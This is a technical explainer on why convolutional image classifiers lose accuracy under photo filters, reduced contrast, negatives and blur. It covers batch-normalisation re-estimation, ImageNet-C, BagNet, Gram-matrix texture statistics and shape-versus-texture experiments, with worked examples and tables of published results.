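If the three rows of $M$ are identical and there is no tint, the resulting picture is grey. Photo app filters apply several such steps in sequence and often add effects that vary across the frame, such as dark corners.

Most of these operations destroy little information. Removing colour destroys more, because it reduces the three numbers for each pixel to one. Anyone who knows the settings can reverse a contrast scaling, a rising tone curve or an invertible colour matrix, apart from what rounding and clipping have removed. Rounding matters only at extreme settings. For example, at 5% contrast, a picture stored with 256 levels of brightness keeps about 13 of them. Lost information is therefore a poor explanation for errors on mildly filtered photographs.

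### One edge at low contrast

Suppose that a first-layer filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1, and lies across an edge where the brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Its response is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Scaling the contrast to 15% about a mean of 0.5 changes the two values to 0.455 and 0.545, and the response falls to 0.09. In general,

$$\sum_i w_i x'_i = c\sum_i w_i x_i + (1-c)\,m\sum_i w_i$$

The weights of an edge filter add up to zero, so lowering the contrast shrinks its response in proportion. For a filter that measures brightness, lowering the contrast also adds a constant to the response.

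A smaller response would do no harm if everything after it shrank too. But ResNet-50, like most convolutional networks since 2015, passes each channel's response $y$ through batch normalisation:

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the training photographs. Training determines the scale $\gamma$ (unrelated to the tone curve's $\gamma$) and the shift $\beta$. All four are fixed once training ends. In this example, $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 0.2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = -0.5$. The network replaces negative results with zero, as usual.

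| Picture and statistics | Response $y$ | Normalised value $z$ | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full contrast, training statistics | 0.60 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 15% contrast, training statistics | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 15% contrast, statistics from low-contrast pictures ($\sigma = 0.03$) | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

With the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from training, the edge disappears at the first layer, although it is still in the picture. Later layers then receive output with the fainter edges missing and apply their own fixed constants. Measuring $\mu$ and $\sigma$ again on low-contrast pictures restores the edge to full strength.

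The added constants cause all the damage in this example. Weighted sums, pooling and replacing negative values with zero all scale with their input. If a network added no constants, reducing an image's contrast about the mean that the network subtracts from its input would therefore shrink every class score by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. The 2014 GoogLeNet had no batch normalisation, but its layers added fixed constants $b$, which can reduce the response to a weak edge to zero in the same way.

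Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, measured the effect of contrast using ImageNet photographs. They then trained each network for five more passes through the training set, setting the contrast of each photograph at random between 1% and 100%. VGG-16 in the table is an older 16-layer convolutional network.

| Contrast | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 after further training | VGG-16 | VGG-16 after further training | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 after further training |
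|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74% | 74% | 70% | 71% | 77% | 77% |
| 50% | 69% | 74% | 69% | 71% | 77% | 77% |
| 15% | 40% | 74% | 53% | 70% | 74% | 77% |
| 5% | 7% | 71% | 15% | 65% | 49% | 75% |
| 1% | 0% | 52% | 1% | 50% | 0% | 60% |

All three networks lost little accuracy at half contrast. Below that they differed widely, but further training brought each close to its full accuracy even at 5% contrast. The weights before and after this training correlated above 99.9%, with the largest changes in the first layers. The networks could hardly have learned what a thousand kinds of object look like through such small changes, so they almost certainly had the features they needed already.

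How the adjustment works is less clear. Further training normally updates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ along with the weights, which may explain much of the recovery in ResNet-50. But VGG-16 has no batch normalisation and recovered nearly as well, so small changes to ordinary weights and constants can be enough. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner looked for a single responsible filter or layer but did not find one.

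### Twenty Instagram filters

In *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) applied 20 popular Instagram filters to every ImageNet photograph, a more realistic test than reducing contrast to 5%. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on the originals to an average of 67.2% on the filtered images. The Toaster filter lowered accuracy by 29.0 percentage points, and Gotham, which removes colour, lowered it by 21.1. Even the 1977 filter, which changes colours only slightly, lowered it by about 5. Accuracy averaged 62.4% on the ten hardest filters, so it must have averaged about 72% on the other ten.

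The Instagram filters raised ResNet-50's top-5 error from 7.1% to 12.4%, a factor of 1.75. Nobody counted the filtered photographs that GoogLeNet classified correctly in 2014, but if filters raised its error by the same factor, about 8% of the test photographs would have to be filtered to account for 13% of the errors. This is only a rough estimate, because the filters and the network were different.

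Wu and colleagues also measured how much each filter changed the values in ResNet-50's last block of layers. The filters that changed these values the most also reduced accuracy the most. This is limited evidence about the cause of the errors, because the class scores are computed from those values and can't change much unless the values do. The attempts to correct the errors provide better evidence.

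| ResNet-50 on filtered photographs | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.2% |
| Normalisation statistics re-estimated for each filter | 68.9% |
| Added correction module | 71.4% |
| Further training on a small filtered set | 72.5% |
| Further training on all filtered photographs | 74.5% |
| A separately trained network for each filter | 75.6% |

The correction module does not change ResNet-50's weights. At two early points in the network, it standardises each channel by that channel's mean and standard deviation within the picture. It then applies a scale and a shift, which a small additional network predicts from the picture's appearance, and adds the result to the original features. Wu and colleagues trained the module on the small filtered set, which had about six pictures per class for each filter.

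The last row comes within half a point of the accuracy on unfiltered photographs, so the filters had removed very little of the information needed for classification. Re-estimated statistics recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and the module a little under half. New statistics may have helped so little because a colour matrix mixes channels before the first layer. A convolutional filter in that layer tuned to red-green edges then responds to different edges, and no change of scale or mean can undo this.

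If the errors come from unfamiliar image statistics, a correction learned on some classes should also work on others. Wu and colleagues tested this by training the module on filtered pictures of half the classes and testing it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, nearly as much as when the module had trained on all the classes. For these filters, therefore, much of the error was not specific to particular objects.

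Training all of ResNet-50 on the same half of the classes lowered its accuracy on the other half to 60.0%, presumably because it became biased towards the classes it was trained on. The study included no corresponding test with a filter left out of training, so it remains unclear whether a network trained on these 20 filters would perform well on a twenty-first.

### Re-estimating the statistics

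Photo filters are one case of a broader problem. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 kinds of alteration to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five strengths. They include brightness and contrast as well as noise, blur, weather and compression. Because some are harder than others, the benchmark compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet:

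$$\text{corruption error} = \frac{\text{network's error rate, summed over the five strengths}}{\text{AlexNet's error rate, summed over the five strengths}}$$

ResNet-50's corruption error is its error rate on altered photographs as a percentage of AlexNet's. The same ratio is 55% on unaltered photographs, and it rises to 57% for changes in brightness, 71% for contrast, 80% for Gaussian noise and 89% for frosted-glass blur. ResNet-50 therefore keeps almost all of its advantage over AlexNet when the brightness changes, but loses most of it under frosted-glass blur. These ratios don't measure how much each alteration raises ResNet-50's own error rate, because AlexNet's errors rise too.

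In absolute terms, ResNet-50 averages 39.2% on ImageNet-C. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, re-estimated $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each alteration and strength, using the altered photographs without their labels. Accuracy rose to 50.7%, although no weight had changed. They also tested a blend of old and new statistics, for the case where only $n$ altered photographs are available:

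$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

The variance follows the same rule, and $N$ sets the weight of the old statistics. Eight photographs were enough to reach 48.6%. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reached 48.7% with 32 photographs and no blending. On ImageNet-C, both corrections are necessary, because replacing only the mean or only the variance made accuracy worse than replacing neither.

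Two checks support the idea that the gain comes from undoing a shift the pictures share. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the alterations together, so that no common shift remained, re-estimation barely helped. Re-estimation also failed on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The error there stayed above 99%, so those mistakes must have some other cause.

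The gain of 11.5 points is about a third of what ResNet-50 loses on ImageNet-C. Schneider and colleagues infer that the altered pictures still contain the features the networks rely on, which is a fair conclusion for the recovered third. The rest of the loss may come from features that the alteration destroyed, or from distortions that one scale and one shift per channel can't reverse.

The average also hides large differences between alterations. Benz and colleagues give separate figures for the alterations at medium strength, tested on a small network, ResNet-20, with the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10.

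| Alteration | Training statistics | Re-estimated statistics | Network trained on the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
| Motion blur | 65.9% | 75.6% | 90.4% |
| Defocus blur | 83.1% | 83.0% | 91.7% |
| Contrast | 80.6% | 80.6% | 91.6% |
| Brightness | 90.4% | 82.6% | 91.6% |

Re-estimating the statistics helped a great deal with noise but not at all with contrast, which fits poorly with the edge example. The drop of almost 8 points on brightness suggests that estimating the statistics from only 32 pictures itself hurts performance, and this may cancel a real gain on contrast. Even so, the main result from ImageNet-C is weak evidence about colour and contrast. The contrast training by Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner and the correction module for Instagram filters are more direct evidence.

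Batch normalisation itself is not to blame. Schneider and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with a different normalisation and with none. These versions had an average corruption error of about 72%, compared with 76.7% for the standard network and 62.2% for the standard network after its normalisation statistics were re-estimated. A network without batch normalisation still has constants fitted to ordinary photographs, but they are spread through its weights, which makes them harder to correct.

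More varied training pictures can also remove the shift. New statistics lowered the corruption error of the larger ResNeXt-101 from 66.6% to 56.7% when it had trained only on ImageNet. A version first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, many of them presumably filtered, started at 51.7% and hardly improved with new statistics.

### Negative images

A photographic negative replaces every value $x$ with $1 - x$. The edges stay in place, but brightness now falls where it used to rise. The edge filter's response changes from 0.6 to −0.6, and the network replaces the negative value with zero. Another channel may respond to the reversed edge, but the later layers have learned to combine the channels that responded to the original edges. Re-estimating the statistics can't fix this, because dividing by a standard deviation never changes a sign.

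Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives (*On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, 2017).

| Pictures | Ordinary | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| Traffic signs | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| Traffic signs, without colour | 98.1% | 12.3% |

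Ten people who had an example of each traffic sign in front of them scored 98.5% on the ordinary colour signs and 97.3% on their negatives. The networks' sharp drop in accuracy on negatives can't be due to a reliance on texture, because digits and traffic signs have hardly any. It didn't depend on colour either, since the networks did just as badly on the grey signs. They had learned shapes, but as particular arrangements of light and dark.

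Hosseini and colleagues attribute the better result on CIFAR-10 to its more varied training pictures. Birds come in many colours, while stop signs all look much the same. The three collections also differ in other ways, including the number of classes, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that turning a picture into its negative might change the correct label in a collection such as ImageNet, where some classes differ only in colouring. Still, the traffic sign results show that a network can misclassify an object with intact contours for reasons unrelated to texture.

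### People under the same distortions

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with GoogLeNet and two other networks under 12 kinds of image distortion. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise to interrupt further processing, and then chose among 16 broad classes such as "bird" and "chair". Most of the experiments had five or six participants, and together the experiments produced 82,880 answers.

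Networks and people were about equally accurate on grey pictures and on pictures with each colour replaced by its opponent. People had a small lead at low contrast and a much larger one under blur and noise. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) had similarly found that four networks, again including GoogLeNet, tolerated reduced contrast and heavy compression but lost accuracy quickly under blur and noise.

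So neither a loss of colour nor a moderate loss of contrast seems enough to explain why GoogLeNet failed on filtered photographs when a person did not. Instagram filters may be harder because they combine several changes, including uneven ones such as dark corners. Wu and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which ones cause the errors. The use of only 16 broad classes may also hide some of the effect of losing colour, since colour matters more for telling two species of bird apart than for telling a bird from a chair.

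When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on a single distortion, the networks beat people on that distortion by a wide margin, but the skill rarely carried over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to the chance level of about 6% on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. Another network, trained on eight kinds of picture including salt-and-pepper noise, scored only 11 to 14% on uniform noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on uniform noise.

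Training on varied contrast generalised slightly more widely. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's networks became up to about 20% more accurate under tone curves that brighten the shadows, and some of them coped better with strong colour casts. They did not improve on blur or noise. Learning to correct for one alteration seems to help with another only when both change pixel values in a similar way.

Models trained on pictures from the web have already been exposed to many of these alterations. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures in LAION, a web collection used to train such models, so a good score on ImageNet-C no longer proves that a model can handle new distortions. They designed six stranger distortions, of which the closest to a contrast change is a checkerboard that makes alternate squares of the picture lighter and darker.

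A large vision transformer trained on two billion captioned web pictures scored 88.2% on the checkerboard pictures and 99.8% on unaltered ones, choosing from 16 classes. After training on the distortions themselves, it scored 97.8% on the checkerboards. The checkerboard adds false edges as well as changing brightness, so it is a harsher test than a photo filter. The best of the 58 models that Li and colleagues tested did far better on it than the best of 19 people, who saw each picture for two and a half seconds. The best models of 2025 were therefore no longer worse than people at handling uneven brightness.

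Li and colleagues also found that models and people still tended to fail on different pictures. They suspect that the models use cues such as background pixels, so a model that scores higher than a person may not recognise objects in the same way.

### Blur and the loss of fine texture

Errors on filtered photographs are weak evidence of whether a network relies on texture or shape, because a filter affects both in the same way. Scaling the contrast to 15% reduces the difference between neighbouring hairs in a cat's coat by the same proportion as the difference between the cat and the sofa. This would lower a network's accuracy whether it classified by fur or by outline.

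Blur does not affect them equally. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, where the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. It multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern that repeats every $p$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2/p^2}$$

A blur with $s = 2$ leaves less than 1% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, 29% in those that repeat every 8 pixels, and 93% in those that repeat every 32 pixels. Fine fur therefore disappears, while the larger shapes of the body remain. In an example from Dodge and Karam, VGG-16 recognises a Persian cat at low contrast but classifies it as a toy poodle after a blur of this strength. They suggest that blur lowers accuracy because the networks rely on particular textures, and the wide gap in accuracy between people and networks on blurred pictures is consistent with this.

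The failures may have other causes. Blur also softens outlines and erases small parts such as eyes and whiskers, so a network that relied on those would fail too. Networks may also fail because blurred pictures are unfamiliar. In the CIFAR-10 results, new statistics alone recovered about 40% of the accuracy lost to motion blur, without restoring any texture, but they did not help with defocus blur.

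Networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on blurred pictures classified them better than people did, so blurred pictures contain enough information for a convolutional network to classify them. The ordinary networks had trained on sharp photographs, where fine detail was nearly always available, so their training did little to teach them to classify pictures without it.

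## How far small patches and texture statistics can classify

Researchers have shown that fine detail is enough to identify the object in most ImageNet photographs by building classifiers that have little or no access to the arrangement of an object's parts. A network could therefore classify most of these photographs without using outlines.

### The Gram matrix

A patch of gravel looks much like any other patch of gravel, so a description of the texture should record which patterns occur and leave out where they are. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed such a description from the features of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network. If $F_{ik}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $k$ in one layer, the layer's Gram matrix is

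$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

An entry is large when channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same positions. Suppose that one channel responds to fur and another to dark spots, and that the layer has three positions:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry for fur and spots together is 2×1 + 0×3 + 1×0 = 2. Moving the third position to the front gives

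$$F' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G' = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Shuffling the positions of both channels together only changes the order in which the products are added, so the Gram matrix stays the same. Moving one channel without the other can change it. For example, swapping the first two values in the spot channel while leaving the fur channel unchanged raises their shared entry from 2 to 6. The Gram matrix can therefore distinguish spots on fur from spots beside fur, which the channel averages used in global average pooling cannot do.

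To synthesise a texture, Gatys and colleagues computed the Gram matrices of an example picture at several layers. They then started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce the difference between its own matrices $\hat G$ and those of the example. With $N_l$ channels and $M_l$ positions in layer $l$, that layer contributes

$$E_l = \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij}-\hat G^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

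Matching only the first layer produced images close to noise. Matching all layers up to the fourth pooling layer produced textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, except for very regular ones such as brick walls. The method failed when the network had random weights, so it depends on features learned in training.

When the example was an ordinary photograph, the result was a jumble of intact pieces. The pieces got larger as more layers were matched, because deeper units have wider receptive fields. This jumbling fits how people use the word "texture". *Textures vs Non-Textures* made copies of natural images using an older, hand-designed set of statistics that ignore position. The more often observers called an image a texture, the more often they found its copy similar to the original (a correlation of 0.92).

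Gatys and colleagues also tested how well these statistics identify objects. They trained a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums, on the Gram matrices of ImageNet photographs. Top-5 accuracy rose from layer to layer and reached 87.7% at the last pooling layer, compared with 88.6% for the complete VGG-19. They expected something like this because a photograph's label doesn't depend on where the object is.

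This is weaker evidence against the use of global shape than it seems, because each unit in that last pooling layer has a receptive field 268 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel input. A channel there could respond to an entire outline, and the Gram matrix would preserve its response. A proper test has to limit how much of the picture each feature can depend on.

### BagNet

Brendel and Bethge (2019) limited the receptive field in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Their network, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 with most of its filters of width three replaced by filters of width one. A filter of width one combines channels at a single position, so it doesn't enlarge the receptive field. In *bag of local features models*, the page that accompanies the code, Brendel notes that limiting the receptive field this way is equivalent to cutting the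 picture into separate patches.

BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch and turns them into a score for every class. It then averages the scores over all patches and applies the softmax. Each local score depends only on a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, whereas the local scores that an ordinary ResNet-50 averages can each depend on most of the picture. BagNet is named after older "bag-of-features" methods, which counted local patterns regardless of their arrangement and reached at most 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

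BagNet reached 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) gives BagNet's top-1 accuracy. The last column of the table shows how closely BagNet's class scores correlate with those of VGG-16.

| Patch width | Share of the picture | Top-1 accuracy | Correlation with VGG-16 |
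|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 41.4% | 0.70 |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 55.1% | 0.79 |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 61.3% | 0.88 |

Because the final score is a plain average, Brendel and Bethge could trace it back to individual patches. For the tench, many of the strongest patches showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Text identified book jackets, so lettering on T-shirts and websites also raised the "book jacket" score. The flamingo score came mainly from beaks, which made flamingos easy to confuse with storks. The bridegroom score came mainly from the place where the suit meets the neck. In ten randomly chosen photographs, most of the evidence came from the objects and little from backgrounds such as the forest behind a deer.

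Counting the patches that favour each class works nearly as well as using the strength of the evidence in each patch. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original for some thresholds.

The result also holds outside ImageNet and for designs other than BagNet. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a network built for chest X-rays that, like BagNet, classifies patches independently and averages the results. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, it scored only 0.015 lower than a similar network given the whole picture, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

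A vision transformer can do even better than BagNet without the codes that normally give it the position of each patch. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports a top-1 accuracy of 81.2% without these codes, compared with 82.7 to 82.8% with them. Without the codes, shuffling the patches would not change the transformer's output. But unlike BagNet, it can combine the contents of distant patches before classifying the image, for example by giving a wheel more weight when there is a saddle elsewhere. Much of BagNet's disadvantage may therefore come from scoring each patch in isolation and not from ignoring the arrangement. The transformer might also recover some of the arrangement by matching the edges of neighbouring patches.

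### What suffices and what a network uses

BagNet-33 adds up evidence from patches 33 pixels wide, ignoring their positions, and puts the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet's validation photographs. This shows that such evidence is enough to reach that accuracy on ImageNet, but not that ResNet-50 or any other network uses only evidence of this kind.

In ordinary photographs, local details and overall structure nearly always occur together. A picture of a bicycle contains spokes, tyres and a saddle, as well as two wheels joined by a frame. One network could rely on the details and another on the structure, and both would classify the picture as a bicycle. Agreement between BagNet and VGG-16 on such pictures therefore doesn't show whether they use the same evidence.

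The similarity in their errors has the same limitation. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet-33 and ordinary networks have high and low accuracy on much the same classes. But classes that have ambiguous labels or closely resemble other classes are hard for any classifier, whatever features it uses.

For more direct evidence, Brendel and Bethge covered 100 small squares, about 13% of the picture, which they chose using BagNet's patch scores. The probability that VGG-16 gave to its leading class fell to between 0.15 and 0.19 on average, depending on the patch size. Covering the regions chosen by the best of four standard methods for finding influential pixels, all with full access to VGG-16, lowered it to 0.16. So the regions that matter to BagNet also matter to VGG-16. The test doesn't rule out that VGG-16 also uses the arrangement of those regions, because covering them destroys the arrangement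 too.

Brendel and Bethge also tested VGG-16 on photographs scrambled with the texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues. Accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They write that the scrambling makes the task much harder for people, though they give no human scores. The synthesis starts from the statistics of a VGG network's own features, so the scrambled pictures preserve what such a network computes, which gives VGG-16 an advantage over people. The result is good evidence that VGG-16 can classify images without their overall layout, but weaker evidence about other networks. The synthesis does not work with ResNets, for reasons that are not fully understood.

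Brendel and Bethge conclude that many ImageNet networks follow a bag-of-features strategy "at least in part", and these results don't support a stronger claim. Training should produce this strategy, because local features, like the ice around a hockey puck, are enough to predict most labels.

### Where ordinary networks differ from a bag of patches

ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy is about 76%, some 15 points above BagNet-33's, so it probably uses information that BagNet can't. But the gap could also arise because BagNet's narrow filters give it fewer weights. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested this explanation on animal photographs and on sketches by giving a network with 11-pixel receptive fields as many weights as one with 227-pixel fields. The extra weights raised the small-field network's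 accuracy only slightly, and it stayed well below that of the other network.

BagNet's averaging also leads to a prediction that can be tested on any network. If covering the front wheel lowers the "bicycle" score by 2 and covering the back wheel lowers it by 2, covering both must lower it by 4. Each wheel counts the same whatever else is in the picture, so five loose wheels would score higher than a real bicycle. If $\ell(x)$ is the class score for picture $x$ and each $\delta_i$ covers one of several well-separated squares, then for a bag of patches

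$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big) = \sum_i\big[\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\big]$$

A network that needs to see only one wheel would break this rule, because its score might hardly change until both wheels are covered. Brendel and Bethge covered regularly spaced squares of each picture, first one at a time and then all together (about a quarter of the picture), and correlated the two sides of the equation. For VGG-16 the correlation was high once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. It was lower for deeper and more accurate networks. This is a lenient test, because the correlation would be perfect even if the joint effect were always half the sum.

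Covering squares of the image also affected the deeper networks less. When the squares chosen by BagNet-17 were covered, the average probability of the leading class was 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50, 0.33 for DenseNet-169 and 0.37 for ResNet-152. This suggests that deeper networks behave less like bag-of-patches classifiers. Depth is unlikely to be the only reason, because DenseNet-169 has more layers than ResNet-152 but a lower probability, and the networks may have started from different probabilities.

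Farahat and colleagues changed the arrangement of features inside the network, which avoids the artificial edges that come from cutting up a photograph. They trained a base network with small receptive fields, froze it, and trained a second network on its features, with receptive fields that covered the whole picture. One version of the second network received the features in their proper places, and another received them in a fixed, shuffled order.

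The second network raised accuracy a lot on sketches and a little on ImageNet when the features kept their positions. Shuffling the features eliminated the gain on ImageNet, so that gain must have come from their arrangement and not just from the additional layers.

Farahat and colleagues then shuffled the features at test time in networks that had trained with the proper arrangement. The effect varied between ImageNet classes. In the base network with 11-pixel fields, some classes kept 91% of their score, which combines how many members of a class the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class, while others kept 5%. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebra were among the least affected. Water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts, which have less distinctive surfaces, were among the most affected. This fits the 2014 analysis, which found lower accuracy on untextured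 classes.

Convolutional networks can learn spatial relations, and they do so more for some classes than for others. Farahat and colleagues found that this learning stops at an intermediate scale. Even on sketches, accuracy improved little once the base network's receptive fields were wider than 47 pixels, or about 4% of the picture. They suggest that medium-sized features are most useful for classification because small ones occur in too many classes and large ones vary too much within a class. Their composite networks show what convolutional networks can learn, which may differ from what an ordinary ResNet-50 learns.

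Doshi and colleagues tested ordinary networks on pairs of pictures that can't be distinguished by local evidence alone. In one pair, the same 16 square pieces, made by an image generator, form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model solves a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly among nine categories, so random guessing would solve 1.2% of pairs. A classifier that scored each piece separately would solve no pairs, because it would give both pictures the same label.

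| Model | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | about 76% | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 (vision transformer trained without labels) | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP (vision transformer trained on captions) | 75.0% | 77.8% |

BagNet's patches can straddle the seams between pieces, so its near-chance scores also show that the seams alone don't reveal the answer. ResNet-50 did only slightly better. All these scores are consistent with a set of 72 pairs, of which BagNet-33 would have solved 4 and ResNet-50 12, too few to be confident about the difference. The pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, so some failures may be due to the unfamiliar style.

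In the last two rows, SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. High accuracy on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model can use the arrangement of parts.

### Where texture and local shape overlap

BagNet can use local shapes, such as typewriter keys and beaks, as well as texture, so its results do not show that texture alone is enough to classify photographs. A local shape is the contours and arrangement within a small part of an object. An eye, for example, has a dark disc inside a pale almond, with no repeating pattern. BagNet discards the positions of patches relative to one another but keeps the arrangement within each patch, and a patch 33 pixels wide can hold an eye, a beak or a small wheel as well as a piece of fur.

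A statistic can ignore the position of each feature and still depend on shape if some of the features respond to shapes. The Gram matrix is an example, because a channel that responds to eyes contributes to it just as a channel for fur does. A synthesised "texture" of a photograph can therefore contain intact parts of objects.

The 9-pixel BagNet comes closer to a test of texture. In a 224-pixel picture, a patch of that size can show edges, colours and fine surface detail, but seldom a recognisable part of an object. The network still classified 41.4% of photographs correctly, a high score for a task with 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 20 percentage points higher with 33-pixel patches, and the gain could come from local shapes, from coarser textures such as a zebra's stripes, or from both.

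The distinction between local shape and texture matters for the usual explanation of networks' errors. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) contrasts "local textures" with "global object shapes", a division with no category for small, distinctive parts such as a beak. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, treat local shape as a separate category and conclude, from experiments that include shuffling pieces of photographs, that convolutional networks rely on it most. The two papers disagree partly about what networks do and partly about what to call these small parts.

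Farahat and colleagues prefer to distinguish local from global features, rather than texture from shape, because a local feature such as a dog's nose can be either texture or shape. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (2021) combines the two distinctions into four categories. Its example of a local texture is a field of rape blossom, where a small sample is enough to identify the class. A large background that a network uses as a whole counts as a global texture.

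### Texture for networks and texture for people

Even for pure textures, a network's representation may not match what people see. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) computed Gram matrices from 12 ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and five ResNets, for 5,640 photographs from the Describable Textures Dataset. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2016) describe this dataset in *Deep Filter Banks for Texture Recognition, Description, and Segmentation*. People had sorted the photographs into 47 categories, such as "striped", "blotchy" and "woven".

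For each network, de Paolis and colleagues grouped photographs with similar Gram matrices into 47 clusters and measured how much information a photograph's cluster gives about its human-assigned category. Perfect agreement would give $\log_2 47 \approx 5.5$ bits. The best result was about 2.7 bits, roughly enough to narrow 47 equally likely categories to seven. Deeper layers generally did better than early ones.

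Half of the maximum is a poor match, but the test may account for some of the shortfall. A texture can be both blotchy and woven, and the study does not report how consistently a second group of people would sort the same photographs. The clustering also gives each entry of the Gram matrix a fixed weight, whereas a trained classifier could give more weight to the entries that matter to people.

Networks whose features better predict brain activity and behaviour in object recognition did not have more human-like texture clusters. Across 12 networks, the correlation between how human-like the clusters were and the overall score on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks predict such data, was −0.13. This makes a strong positive relationship unlikely, but with so few networks a moderate one remains possible.

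Gram matrices can work well for copying a texture even if they work poorly for grouping textures, so these results are compatible with the success of texture synthesis. *Beyond Bouma's window* describes synthesized textures as often indistinguishable from the originals. A copy looks right if its Gram matrices match the original's closely enough to preserve everything a person would notice, even if the matrices also contain much that nobody would. When two different textures are compared, the distance between their matrices includes those unnoticed differences, so two fabrics that both look "woven" to a person can be far apart by this measure.

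## Experiments that separate shape from texture

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur, the ears and the outline all indicate a cat, so a correct label doesn't reveal which of them the network used. Experiments that separate these cues have given conflicting results for ResNet-50, partly because some measure which cue determines the label when two cues indicate different classes, while others measure how much accuracy the network loses when one cue is missing.

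### The cue-conflict experiment

If networks classify by texture, they should label a cat with elephant skin "elephant". For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues tested ten people and four networks on such pictures. They made them from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as "cat", "bottle" and "keyboard", and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. For an animal, the texture was usually a close-up of skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their texture was many bottles side by side. The researchers used only object photographs and texture pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

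A style-transfer program then combined an object with a texture. Like the texture synthesis of Gatys and colleagues, it repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a picture, but it reduces two differences at once:

$$E = \alpha\sum_{i,k}\left(F_{ik}-\hat F_{ik}\right)^2 + \beta\sum_l E_l$$

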